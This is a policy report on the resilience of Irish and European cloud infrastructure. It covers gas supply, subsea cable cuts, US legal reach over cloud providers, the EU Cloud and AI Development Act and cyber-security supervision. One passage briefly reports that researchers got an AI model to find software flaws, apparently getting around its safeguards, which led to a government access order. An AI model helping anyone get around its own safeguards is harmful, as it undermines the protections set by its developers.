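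A data centre with its own power plant can keep running when the grid is short of power, and can sell surplus electricity to other customers. If the plant is on the site, the electricity does not travel over crowded lines into Dublin. A data centre that runs mainly on its own turbines also takes less from the grid, so less demand can drop off the grid during a fault. Turbines that normally stand idle do not provide this last benefit.

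For now, the plant will mostly burn gas. The renewable requirement does not prevent this, because it applies to the whole year. A data centre that uses 50 MW on average would need about 133 MW of wind turbines to cover 80% of its consumption, if the turbines average 30% of their maximum output. On a calm, freezing evening the turbines might produce almost nothing, and the data centre would need gas just when homes needed it most for heating.

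The CRU calculates that 17 planned data centres would use as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than Ireland has. It warns that finding enough gas in extreme cold will be hard, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Under the proposed remedy, data centres would get cheaper gas on condition that the supplier can interrupt it.

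Interruptible gas supply protects households, but it makes on-site gas generation less reliable as a backup. If gas runs short, the supplier cuts off the data centre's turbines. The data centre then turns to the grid, which relies heavily on gas-fired power stations facing the same shortage. Most of Ireland's gas arrives from Britain through two subsea pipelines, both fed by a single connection to the British network at Moffat in Scotland. The turbines and the grid therefore depend heavily on the same gas supply. Diesel stored on site would provide backup power that doesn't depend on gas, for as long as the fuel lasted.

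### Subsea cable routes

A data centre needs electricity to run, and its foreign customers can use it only if their data can cross the sea. Modern subsea cables contain several pairs of glass fibres and, in deep water, are often no thicker than a garden hose.

Most of the cables from Ireland to Britain leave from around Dublin or from Wexford, and land in Wales or north-west England. AEC-1 crosses the Atlantic from Mayo to Long Island, and EXA Express connects Cork with Nova Scotia and Somerset. Havfrue runs from New Jersey to Denmark with a branch to Mayo, which gives Ireland a route to the continent that avoids Britain, though most Irish traffic to the continent still crosses Britain. The Celtic Interconnector, a power cable under construction between Cork and Brittany, will also carry optical fibre. Amazon plans a cable from Maryland to Cork for 2028.

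About 75% of transatlantic cables pass through or near Irish waters, according to *Secure Connections*, a 2026 IIEA paper by FitzGerald and Colfer. Many of them do not land in Ireland. A break in one of these cables off the Irish coast might affect London or Paris more than Dublin.

### Rerouting and repair after a cut

When a cable breaks, the routers at each end stop advertising that path, and other routers choose another, usually within seconds or minutes. The new path may be much longer. If traffic between Dublin and Frankfurt had to go through New York, the round trip would take about ten times as long. Few people would notice the delay in an email, but it would badly slow a database that waits for Frankfurt to confirm each change.

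The number of cable cuts Ireland could withstand depends on spare capacity. If eight cables of equal capacity are each half full, four could fail and the other four could still carry all the traffic. If each is 75% full, only two could fail. Real cables differ in capacity, and several may share a beach or a landing station, so one digger on land could damage as many cables as several anchors at sea. Operators keep their traffic levels confidential, so outsiders cannot work out a reliable number for Ireland.

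Tonga had one international cable, and was almost cut off for five weeks when a volcanic eruption broke it in 2022. When several cables broke in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays, but their traffic continued by other routes. These cases are a rough guide for Ireland, whose situation is much closer to the Red Sea case.

Subsea cable cuts that isolated Ireland would affect some users more than others. A waterworks in Cork could still reach a data centre in Dublin over land, unless the service checked passwords on a server abroad. A hospital in Poland would lose access to the whole Irish cloud region.

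To repair a cable, engineers send pulses of light along it and time the reflections to find the break. A ship then hauls up both ends, splices in a new piece and lowers the cable again. This usually takes several days to a few weeks, and winter storms in the Atlantic can delay it further. When the C-Lion1 cable between Finland and Germany broke in November 2024, it was back in service after ten days. Several simultaneous cuts would take longer to repair because there are few repair ships. If one ship needed ten days for each cable, the fourth cable would be out of service for 40 days.

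### Recorded damage and suspected sabotage

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, estimates that 150 to 200 subsea cable faults occur worldwide each year, and that fishing gear and anchors cause most of them. Investigators can often easily establish that an anchor damaged a cable, but they find it very hard to show that the crew intended the damage.

| Incident | What investigators established | What remains suspicion |
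|---|---|---|
| Svalbard, January 2022 | One of two cables to the Norwegian islands failed, probably through human activity | Who did it, and whether it was deliberate |
| Gulf of Finland, October 2023 | A ship's anchor broke the Balticconnector gas pipeline | Whether the crew intended it; China called it an accident |
| Gulf of Finland, December 2024 | The tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across a power cable and four data cables | Whether anyone ordered it |
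| Irish Sea, November 2024 | The Russian ship *Yantar* operated near cables, and the Irish navy escorted it away | Whether it was mapping them for a later attack |

The last of these involved no known damage. FitzGerald and Colfer also quote an estimate that Russian sabotage against European infrastructure rose by 246% between 2023 and 2024. That figure covers many kinds of infrastructure, so it does not measure attacks on cables. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a state that wanted to cut a cable and deny it would probably use an anchor.

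### Who can watch and defend the cables

Cable owners know within moments that a cable has broken, but they have no power to stop a ship, so that job falls to navies. Ireland is responsible for almost a million square kilometres of sea, but FitzGerald and Colfer report that in 2025 it could keep only two naval vessels operational at a time, mainly because it lacked crews. The government has announced spending on radar and sonar, which would help to identify a culprit, but one academic at the IIEA's discussions pointed out that they are not defensive technologies.

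Even a well-equipped navy has limited legal power to protect subsea cables, because beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast a state generally needs the flag state's consent to board a ship. Finland boarded the *Eagle S* after it had entered Finnish waters, and prosecuted three of its officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the cable damage had happened outside Finnish territory.

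Patrols can deter some attackers, but no navy can guard every kilometre of cable. Participants in the IIEA's discussions therefore put more weight on redundancy, meaning spare cables on separate routes. The paper suggests a tax credit for companies that invest in resilience. Vodafone, the IIEA's partner on the project, could benefit from such a credit, though this does not make the argument for spare routes wrong. A company that leases capacity on two cables can start more cheaply by asking whether both come ashore at the same landing station.

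## Foreign ownership and control of the cloud

Irish and EU law apply to a data centre in Dublin, but the company that owns it may also have to obey the American government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run their European businesses through local subsidiaries. Each American parent can replace its subsidiary's directors, and the parent's engineers write the software and may be able to log in to the machines. The American government may therefore be able to obtain data from Dublin, or stop a service there, by ordering the parent to do it.

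This means two providers could also fail together because they answer to the same government. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market. If a hospital picked its main and backup providers at random, in proportion to market share, both would be American about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the three companies held 32%, 26% and 12%, the hospital would pick the same one twice only about 18% of the time. Adding a second provider therefore protects the hospital better against a fault at one company than against an order from the American government.

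European governments want more digital sovereignty, which is a state's or union's ability to control the digital systems on which it depends.

### Orders to disclose data

The law on foreign access to cloud data grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs investigation. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. Congress changed the law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had decided the case, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant.

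The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. A parent company that controls its Irish subsidiary's data cannot refuse on the grounds that the servers are in Ireland.

The Act does not let officials search European files at will. To read the contents of an email or document, investigators normally need a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause that the material contains evidence of a crime. The legal standard is lower for records such as account names and login times. The Act also does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store.

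A provider can challenge an order under the Act's own procedure only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and if disclosure could break the law of a country that has signed a special agreement with the US government. Britain and Australia have signed one. The EU began negotiating one in 2019, but progress has been slow. Without an agreement, a provider can still ask the court to consider the conflict with foreign law, but the judge may order disclosure anyway. Obeying could then break EU data protection law, which does not accept a foreign court order alone as sufficient reason to transfer personal data.

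It is hard to know how often American authorities obtain European public bodies' data from cloud providers. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over under an American order, but added that this had never happened. Amazon said the same year that it had given the American government no business or government content stored outside the United States since 2020. Outsiders cannot check these statements, because courts can forbid providers from disclosing requests.

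Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without an individual warrant. This was a main reason the EU's Court of Justice struck down a transatlantic data agreement in 2020.

European ownership reduces this exposure but does not always end it. The CLOUD Act applies to providers under US jurisdiction, which can include a European company with enough business in America. In 2025 a Canadian judge upheld a police order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over customer data held on servers in France and elsewhere. The order created a conflict between Canadian and French law.

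### Sanctions and orders to suspend service

American sanctions forbid American companies from serving listed people and organisations. Most of these rules do not directly bind foreign subsidiaries, but an American parent is not allowed to help its subsidiary provide a service that the parent could not legally provide itself. A subsidiary that depends on its parent's software and engineers would therefore struggle to keep serving a sanctioned customer.

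In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, and accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product.

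Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned the company because Rosneft, a Russian oil company, owns nearly half of it. The sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara's email and other services within days, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

A company can also withdraw services without being ordered to. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's European data centres for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people welcomed the decision, but a parent company can disable services for other customers in the same way.

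### Remote administration and updates

Cloud engineers fix faults remotely and install new software many times a day. Anyone who controls these engineers' accounts or the update system could read data, weaken a defence or stop a service. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed that one vendor can disrupt computers around the world even by accident.

The United States has worried about the same exposure. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to judge what they did. Microsoft ended the practice for that department.

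Governments have also tried to compel companies to write software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to create a program that would weaken the lock on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The two cases show that the access exists and that a government has sought to use a similar power, but neither involved a government sabotaging a foreign cloud customer.

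### Access to AI models and chips

A government can also cut off foreign access to the newest AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order included no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

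Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everybody. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to find software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos from 26 June, with government approval. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

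Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds stopped too, so choosing a local data centre did not keep the service available to European customers. The harm was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital that had tested its software with an older model could have gone back to it.

Chips differ from cloud services because the buyer keeps them. When the United States began to bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, chips already in Chinese data centres kept running. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have let ten EU countries, including Ireland, buy such chips freely while capping sales to the other 17. This would have divided the single market by limiting which member states could build large AI data centres. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

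### What keys, subsidiaries and sovereign clouds protect

If the customer encrypts its data and keeps the only key on its own equipment, a provider ordered to hand over the data can supply only encrypted files. This works well for backups. However, a model cannot normally calculate with encrypted readings, so the water works' cloud server has to decrypt them in its memory, where somebody who controls the machine might copy them. Some processors encrypt data in memory, which makes copying much harder, but the customer then has to trust the processor's maker. Holding the key does not protect the customer against a suspension of the service, because it would still lose access to its files.

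A local subsidiary gives the customer a European company to sue and a European regulator to complain to. It is weak protection against the parent, because the CLOUD Act can require a US parent to hand over data held by its subsidiary if the parent has control of that data.

Companies use the term "sovereign cloud" for several arrangements. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, which it still owns. The cloud's staff live in the EU, and Amazon says they could keep it running if it lost contact with the rest of the company. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's software in its own French data centres and checks updates before installing them. A third kind of provider, such as Germany's StackIT, is European-owned and builds more of its service from open-source software.

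| Protection | Disclosure order | Suspension order | Harmful update | Loss of new models or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Strong for stored data, weaker for data in use | None | Little | None |
| Local subsidiary | Little | Little | Little | None |
| Hyperscaler's separate European cloud | Some, if local staff can refuse the parent | Some, if it can run alone | Some, if local staff inspect the code | None |
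| European operator with American software | Strong | Strong at first, weaker as updates stop | Depends on inspection | Little |
| European operator with software it controls | Strong, unless it has American business | Strong | Strong against American orders | Little |

S3NS could keep its servers running if Google had to withdraw, but its software would become less secure each month without Google's fixes. The only good protection in the last column is to keep a model on machines the customer controls. The dosing adviser is small enough for this, and a utility can also download an open-weight language model, whose parameters the maker has published. A foreign government could block the next version of a model but could not remove a copy the customer already holds.

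### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Anthropic order, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) to expand European computing and reduce dependence on foreign providers. The Act would aim to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growth of 17% to 25% a year. Governments would speed up permits and grid connections, partly through acceleration zones, and support projects that spread capacity more evenly. The Commission describes existing capacity as limited and geographically concentrated. Dublin, Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris have about half of Europe's capacity, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*.

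More capacity would not by itself change who controls it. Suppose Europe has 100 units of capacity, of which European companies own 15 and foreign companies own 85. If capacity triples and the shares stay the same, European companies will own 45 units and foreign companies 255. To own half of the tripled capacity, European companies would need 150 units, ten times their original 15.

The proposal therefore addresses foreign control through public procurement. Member states would assess which public services need protection from foreign control, and public bodies would have to buy cloud services at a matching "assurance level". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for four levels. Mondaq gives the Commission's working assumptions about the share of public-sector work that would fall under most of the levels. The 9% for level 3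 is the remainder after subtracting those shares from the total.

| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Share of public workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, servers and customer data in the EU | Usually | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU; an outside audit; a security certificate | Yes, with safeguards against its parent and home government | About 20% |
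| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens; no foreign control of the provider | Only if the Commission recognises its home country | About 9% |
| 4 | The highest security certificate; no foreign control of the software | No | About 1% |

Even level 1 would exclude some companies. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within two days, so Chinese-owned providers would probably not qualify.

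At level 2, an American provider would have to show that it had prevented foreign governments from reading customer data or disrupting the service, and that its parent could not make it obey foreign sanctions. If auditors take "prevented" to mean certainty, no American provider can pass while the CLOUD Act applies to its parent, but the large ones probably can if auditors accept encryption and a separate European staff. Mondaq reports that the industry sees this level as the turning point.

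Level 3 excludes American companies acting alone, but a European company could still run American software if auditors can examine the code and the company has a plan to replace the software. S3NS is the obvious candidate to qualify this way, but it would probably fail level 4 because Google decides how the software develops.

The Commission could open level 3 to providers from a country that protects personal data adequately, cannot force companies to degrade or disrupt a service, and keeps its own market open to European providers. Even a friendly country might struggle to meet these conditions. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after a reported secret order from the British government.

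Sensitive data at level 4 could never leave the EU, so a member state facing invasion could copy its registers to another member state but not, for example, to Canada. At the lower levels, a public body could explicitly ask for a copy outside the EU. None of the levels covers hardware, so even a level 4 service could depend on American chips.

The rules would apply to public bodies, so whether they covered the water works' dosing adviser would depend partly on who owned the works. A private utility could keep any provider. Eurosmart (2026), which represents Europe's digital security industry, wants both public and private organisations in highly critical sectors to use level 3 or 4 services.

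### Parliament and the Council

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before it becomes law, and according to Mondaq this is unlikely before 2027. Agence Europe's *Tech Sovereignty Package is “moving in the right direction”* reports that ministers welcomed the general direction on 9 June but thought everything would depend on the details.

By November Parliament had a draft report, which members use as the basis for negotiating amendments. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that members want more European control over essential technology and a stronger domestic industry. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans* reports that the telecoms lobby welcomed the draft's direction but warned against extending the mandatory rules to private operators of critical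 services.

Ireland chaired the Council in the second half of 2026 and was drafting its position. Wade, a critic of the industry, writes that the Irish revisions would make it easier for American companies to qualify as sovereign, as their lobbyists had asked.

### The case for European-owned capacity

Supporters of European-owned capacity argue that no contract can bind a foreign government. Microsoft or Amazon may sincerely promise to keep serving a European hospital and then receive a lawful order to stop. Data centres take years to build, so European-owned ones have to exist before an emergency. Each hospital gains too little from them to pay for them alone, so supporters want governments to guarantee demand. A credible alternative could also discourage foreign governments from threatening a cut-off in a trade dispute, because the threat would achieve less.

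European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission. This suggests that ordinary competition will not soon produce a European alternative to foreign providers. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which Austria presented to ministers, calls digital sovereignty a key issue for Europe's future because Europe depends on a few large international providers.

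European companies do not all want the same rules. Connect Europe (2026), the telecoms lobby, supports the proposal but fears that acceleration zones would favour a few large companies able to outspend smaller ones. It wants faster permits everywhere, which would help its members build the small data centres they want across their networks. Its concern about the zones is still reasonable, because hyperscalers can fill a new zone faster than anyone else.

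### The case against the ownership rules

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly non-European, consider the proposal discriminatory. In CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), business groups representing companies from the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia remind ministers that their members invested in Europe because its rules were open and predictable.

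The best argument against levels 3 and 4 is that a provider's eligibility depends partly on its owner's nationality, however good its engineering. A Japanese company with excellent encryption, European staff and no history of government interference would fail level 3 until the Commission recognised Japan, while a European company with weaker defences might pass if it held the required certificate. Foreign governments could respond with similar rules against European companies.

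Hyperscalers argue that scale also improves their security, because they see attacks on millions of customers. American cloud providers helped Ukraine keep its public services running during the invasion. A ministry that left such a provider to avoid a rare order from a foreign government might become more exposed to criminal attacks, which are more frequent.

The record does not clearly favour American or European providers. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email, and a US government review board called the intrusion preventable. In 2021 a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg, and some customers permanently lost their data. Neither scale nor European ownership is enough to prevent serious failures. A fair comparison would need incident rates for similar customers, which providers do not publish.

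Cost is another objection. Peters (2026), in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*, presents a study that puts the cost at six times the Commission's estimate, which would make that estimate about €19 billion. Peters writes for CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. The Commission's internal reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, also raised concerns. Its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records a negative second opinion before the board let the proposal proceed. In it, the board asks the Commission to include the cost of moving between providers in its summary of costs and benefits.

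### Critics who expect little change

Some critics think the rules are too weak. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and the legal scholar Kristina Irion, predicts that the law will probably preserve the status quo. Only activities that help preserve "public order" would qualify for the higher levels. The other 70% or so would stay at level 1 without a full assessment of the risks. The framework could also become a ceiling if public bodies could not ask for more.

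Warso and Irion also expect American "sovereign cloud" offers to qualify at level 2. On the Commission's assumptions, about 90% of public-sector work would then remain open to American companies. Warso and Irion want public bodies to use several providers by default and choose open-source software first, which would make it easier to leave any provider, European or foreign. They also want an independent board to oversee the system, because a foreign government could pressure the Commission over a trade deal.

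The Balanced Economy Project calls the levels "a labelling exercise" and objects that no European provider controls everything from hardware to software. Lacking this control would not stop a provider from reaching level 4, since hardware does not count, but it supports Open Future's complaint that the levels leave out an important dependency.

The Commission's own buying illustrates how hard it is to avoid American technology. In April 2026 it chose four companies to supply sovereign cloud services for six years. The International Institute of Communications' *April 2026 Regulatory Watch* (2026) lists them as Post Telecom, StackIT, Scaleway and Proximus, all European. But the Balanced Economy Project names S3NS, which uses Google software, as one of the four. It values the contract at €180 million, or €30 million a year, which is far too little to build a competitor to Amazon.

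### Ireland's position

Ireland gains tax, jobs and investment from being the European home of American technology companies. The plan to triple data centre capacity suits Ireland's ambitions but not its electricity grid. The ownership rules would count against the companies it has attracted. Mondaq concludes that few member states have more at stake.

A host state can make a reasonable case for keeping the rules loose. American companies have the money and experience to build capacity now, and when they build in Ireland, European regulators can inspect them. Small countries without large cloud companies of their own might also find that switching to European suppliers mostly means depending on French or German companies instead of American ones, although those suppliers would be subject to EU law and courts.

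Any country that chairs the Council has its own interests, but it is supposed to mediate impartially. When Ireland took over, more than 70 academics asked it to step back from negotiations on certain digital laws, according to Wade. Some experts quoted in The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) thought Ireland's interests overlapped too much with the industry's. Although Ireland cannot adopt a Council position without enough support from other governments, the chair writes the compromise texts, so a host state had unusual influence over how "sovereign" would be defined.

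### Questions of fact behind the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how often governments will use these powers. The Anthropic order took effect within hours, which supports the case for having alternatives already in place. But it lasted less than three weeks and cut off Americans too. Too few cases exist to calculate a yearly risk, which also depends on political relations that can change quickly.

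It is easier to investigate whether level 2 safeguards would work. An auditor could disconnect a hyperscaler's European cloud from its parent for a month, lock out all staff abroad, and record which services failed and which security fixes did not arrive. This would test protection against suspension, but not whether an American court could force the parent to obtain data from European employees who refused to hand it over.

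Public buying may also be too small to build an industry. Levels 3 and 4 would cover about 10% of public-sector work. If the public sector bought a fifth of all cloud services (a hypothetical figure), the reserved part would be about 2% of the market. European suppliers might grow from that base if private customers followed, but 2% alone would not give them the hyperscalers' economies of scale.

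Ireland would have less to fear if the rules reserved only 2% of the market, because American companies would have little reason to leave Dublin. But Europe would remain almost as dependent on those companies as before. Broader rules would make Europe more independent, but Ireland would have more to lose.

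## Supervising cloud and data-centre providers

Someone has to check that a cloud provider, whoever owns it, is secure enough for the hospitals and utilities that depend on it. In the EU, national authorities are mainly responsible for this under NIS2, the cyber security directive that the European Union (2022) adopted to replace a weaker one from 2016. A directive binds governments, and companies generally have to obey it only once their government has written it into national law, which Ireland has not yet done.

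### What NIS2 requires of providers

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and digital infrastructure. Large cloud and data-centre companies are "essential entities", the more strictly supervised of its two classes. They have to prepare for fires and floods as well as hackers. The minimum measures include backups, disaster recovery, staff training and checks on suppliers. But the measures only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", taking account of cost, and NIS2 sets no limit on how long a service may be down.

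Providers must report significant incidents. Under a Commission regulation from October 2024, a cloud incident is significant if, for example, a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The provider has 24 hours from becoming aware of the incident to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a first assessment of the severity and impact. A final report on the cause is due a month after that assessment.

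These deadlines are too long for the reports to help during most outages. The AWS fault of October 2025 lasted 14 and a half hours, so a similar fault in Dublin could be over before the first warning was due. The reports are more useful afterwards, because the authority that receives one should share it with other affected countries and the EU agency ENISA.

Authorities can inspect an essential entity without waiting for an incident, order an audit at the company's expense, set deadlines for repairs, and appoint an officer to monitor the company. Each country must allow fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may set a higher maximum. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could therefore face a fine of €4 billion under the 2% limit.

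If a company ignores these orders, the authority can have its certificate or authorisation suspended, or ask a court to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it. Suspension would be hard to use against a hyperscaler because cloud companies do not generally need a licence to operate in the EU, and shutting down a cloud region would cut off the hospitals the authority was trying to protect.

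### One supervisor for the whole Union

NIS2 normally puts a company under the authorities of the country where it is established. Cloud and data-centre providers often have subsidiaries in many countries, so they answer only to the country of their main establishment, where they predominantly make decisions about managing cyber security risk. If that country is unclear, or the company makes those decisions outside the EU, its main establishment is in the country where it carries out its security operations. If that is also unclear, it is the country where the company has the most employees.

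Suppose an American provider takes its security decisions in Seattle and splits its European security operations evenly between Dublin and Warsaw. Neither of the first two tests determines which country supervises it. If the company has 6,000 employees in Ireland and 4,000 in Poland, Ireland supervises it.

Which country supervises a provider does not depend on where its servers are. Ireland could supervise a provider's data centres in Frankfurt, while another country supervised some of those around Dublin. Amazon sells cloud services to most European customers through a Luxembourg company, whereas Microsoft and Google mainly use Irish ones. The seller's address does not determine the supervisor either, but it shows that Ireland cannot assume it will supervise every hyperscaler it hosts. National authorities can consult ENISA's register of providers and their main establishments, but the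 public has no right to see it.

Countries also disagree about what counts as a company. Bird & Bird's *NIS2* reports that the Italian authority applies the rule to each legal entity rather than to the whole group. On that reading, a hyperscaler with an Irish cloud company and an Italian data-centre company could have two supervisors.

The main-establishment rule spares providers 27 sets of inspections, but it makes the other 26 countries depend on one authority. Those countries can ask the authority to act, and it can ask them to inspect buildings on their territory. EU data protection law has a similar rule, and critics long accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of being slow and lenient towards the technology companies it supervised. Unlike NIS2, that law gives a board of all the national authorities the power to overrule a national supervisor. In 2023 the board obliged the Irish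 commission to fine Meta, and the fine came to €1.2 billion.

### Ireland's unfinished law

EU governments had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law. In July 2024, Irish ministers approved priority drafting of the bill needed to do this, according to the government's *General Scheme of the National Cyber Security Bill 2024*. They published the bill more than two years later, at the start of December 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*. Parliament still has to pass it.

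By then the European Commission had taken Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). The Dutch Senate passed the Dutch law that week, and it took effect on 15 August, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity Act, Critical Entities Resilience Act formally adopted* (2026). Later that month, The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported what the delay could cost the Irish state.

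The delay matters beyond Ireland. Until the bill passes, Irish authorities have only the 2018 regulations, which allow lighter supervision of cloud services and do not treat data centres as a regulated sector. The main-establishment rule keeps other countries from filling the gap, so a provider whose main establishment is in Ireland has no supervisor anywhere with the full NIS2 powers.

Under the bill, twelve authorities, led by the NCSC, would each supervise their own sectors. The 2024 draft assigned supervision of digital infrastructure to ComReg, the communications regulator. The NCSC, which has never had its own founding law, would gain a legal mandate and the power to share information about threats, assess an organisation's exposure if it consents, and place sensors that detect attacks. Two civil-liberties groups told a parliamentary committee that parts of the draft went beyond NIS2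 and could affect privacy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Concerns on 'bulk collection' of data in bill* (2025).

A shortage of staff may limit supervision more than a lack of legal powers. After the 2021 attack on the health service, the government decided to expand the NCSC from 25 people to at least 70 within five years. These staff also respond to incidents and advise public bodies, so few could work full time on a hyperscaler. ComReg would need its own specialists, and hyperscalers can pay them far more than ComReg can. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC recommended "adequate resourcing" of the supervisory authorities.

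### The gap in the Critical Entities Resilience Directive

Alongside NIS2, the EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive to protect essential services against threats such as sabotage, natural disasters and pandemics. Governments had until July 2026 to identify the critical organisations in eleven sectors. These organisations must assess their risks, take protective measures and report serious disruptions. Ireland put the directive into law in October 2024 through ministerial regulations, which did not need a bill.

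Digital infrastructure is one of the eleven sectors, but most of the duties do not apply to it because NIS2 already covers physical hazards. This avoids having two sets of inspectors check the same physical security measures at a data centre.

The exemption also removes a useful form of European supervision. If an organisation provides the same essential service in at least six member states, the Commission can organise a mission of experts to assess its protection. Such a mission could visit an energy company but not a cloud region near Dublin that serves all 27 countries, although few things in the Union fit the purpose better.

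### The stronger model in finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It is an EU regulation, so it took effect in Ireland without separate Irish legislation.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support its critical functions, and send the register to its regulator. Regulators can combine the registers to see how many banks rely on the same supplier, even when some of them use it through another company. Before signing an important contract, a firm must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one provider. The contract must allow inspections and audits, and the firm needs a tested plan for leaving the provider without interrupting its own services.

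In November 2025 the European financial authorities used the registers to designate 19 providers as critical. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the data-centre landlords Equinix and Digital Realty. Each provider has one of the European authorities as its lead overseer, supported by staff from national regulators. The lead overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

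The overseer's powers to punish providers are weaker than they look. A provider that receives a recommendation has 60 days to accept it or explain why it will not. If the risk is serious enough, national regulators can then order banks to stop using the provider, but that could cause the disruption they want to prevent. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily turnover for up to six months. For a company with annual sales of €200 billion, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day and €1 billion in total, a quarter of the maximum NIS2 fine.

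DORA's main advantage is that it gives financial regulators a register of which firms depend on which providers. Health and water authorities have no such register. NIS2 requires national authorities to inform DORA's oversight forum when they act against a provider designated as critical under DORA, but hospitals have no comparable forum.

### British rules for data centres

The British government made data centres part of the country's critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). This gave the industry a higher priority in emergency planning, but no new legal duties. According to the UK government's *Data centres*, there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience in March 2026. Ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue.

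The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for data centres of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if the owner uses the building only for its own needs. Ofcom could enter buildings, interview staff and impose daily fines. Unlike NIS2, the bill would apply according to where the data centre is, so Ofcom would supervise one near London wherever its owner had its headquarters. If Ireland used the same thresholds, its average hyperscale building, at 43 MW, would be covered, but none of its nine enterprise buildings would be, because they total only 5 MW.

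The government's main example is the failure of two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' NHS trust during a heatwave in July 2022. The failure took down most clinical systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The trust ran the data centres itself, on its own sites. They were almost certainly far below the 10 MW threshold, so the new rules for data centres would not have covered them, although the trust already had security duties as a health provider.

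Operators would have to report incidents within 24 and 72 hours, as under NIS2, and then warn affected customers. They would also have to report some near misses. Late additions to the bill include an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a possible ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers.

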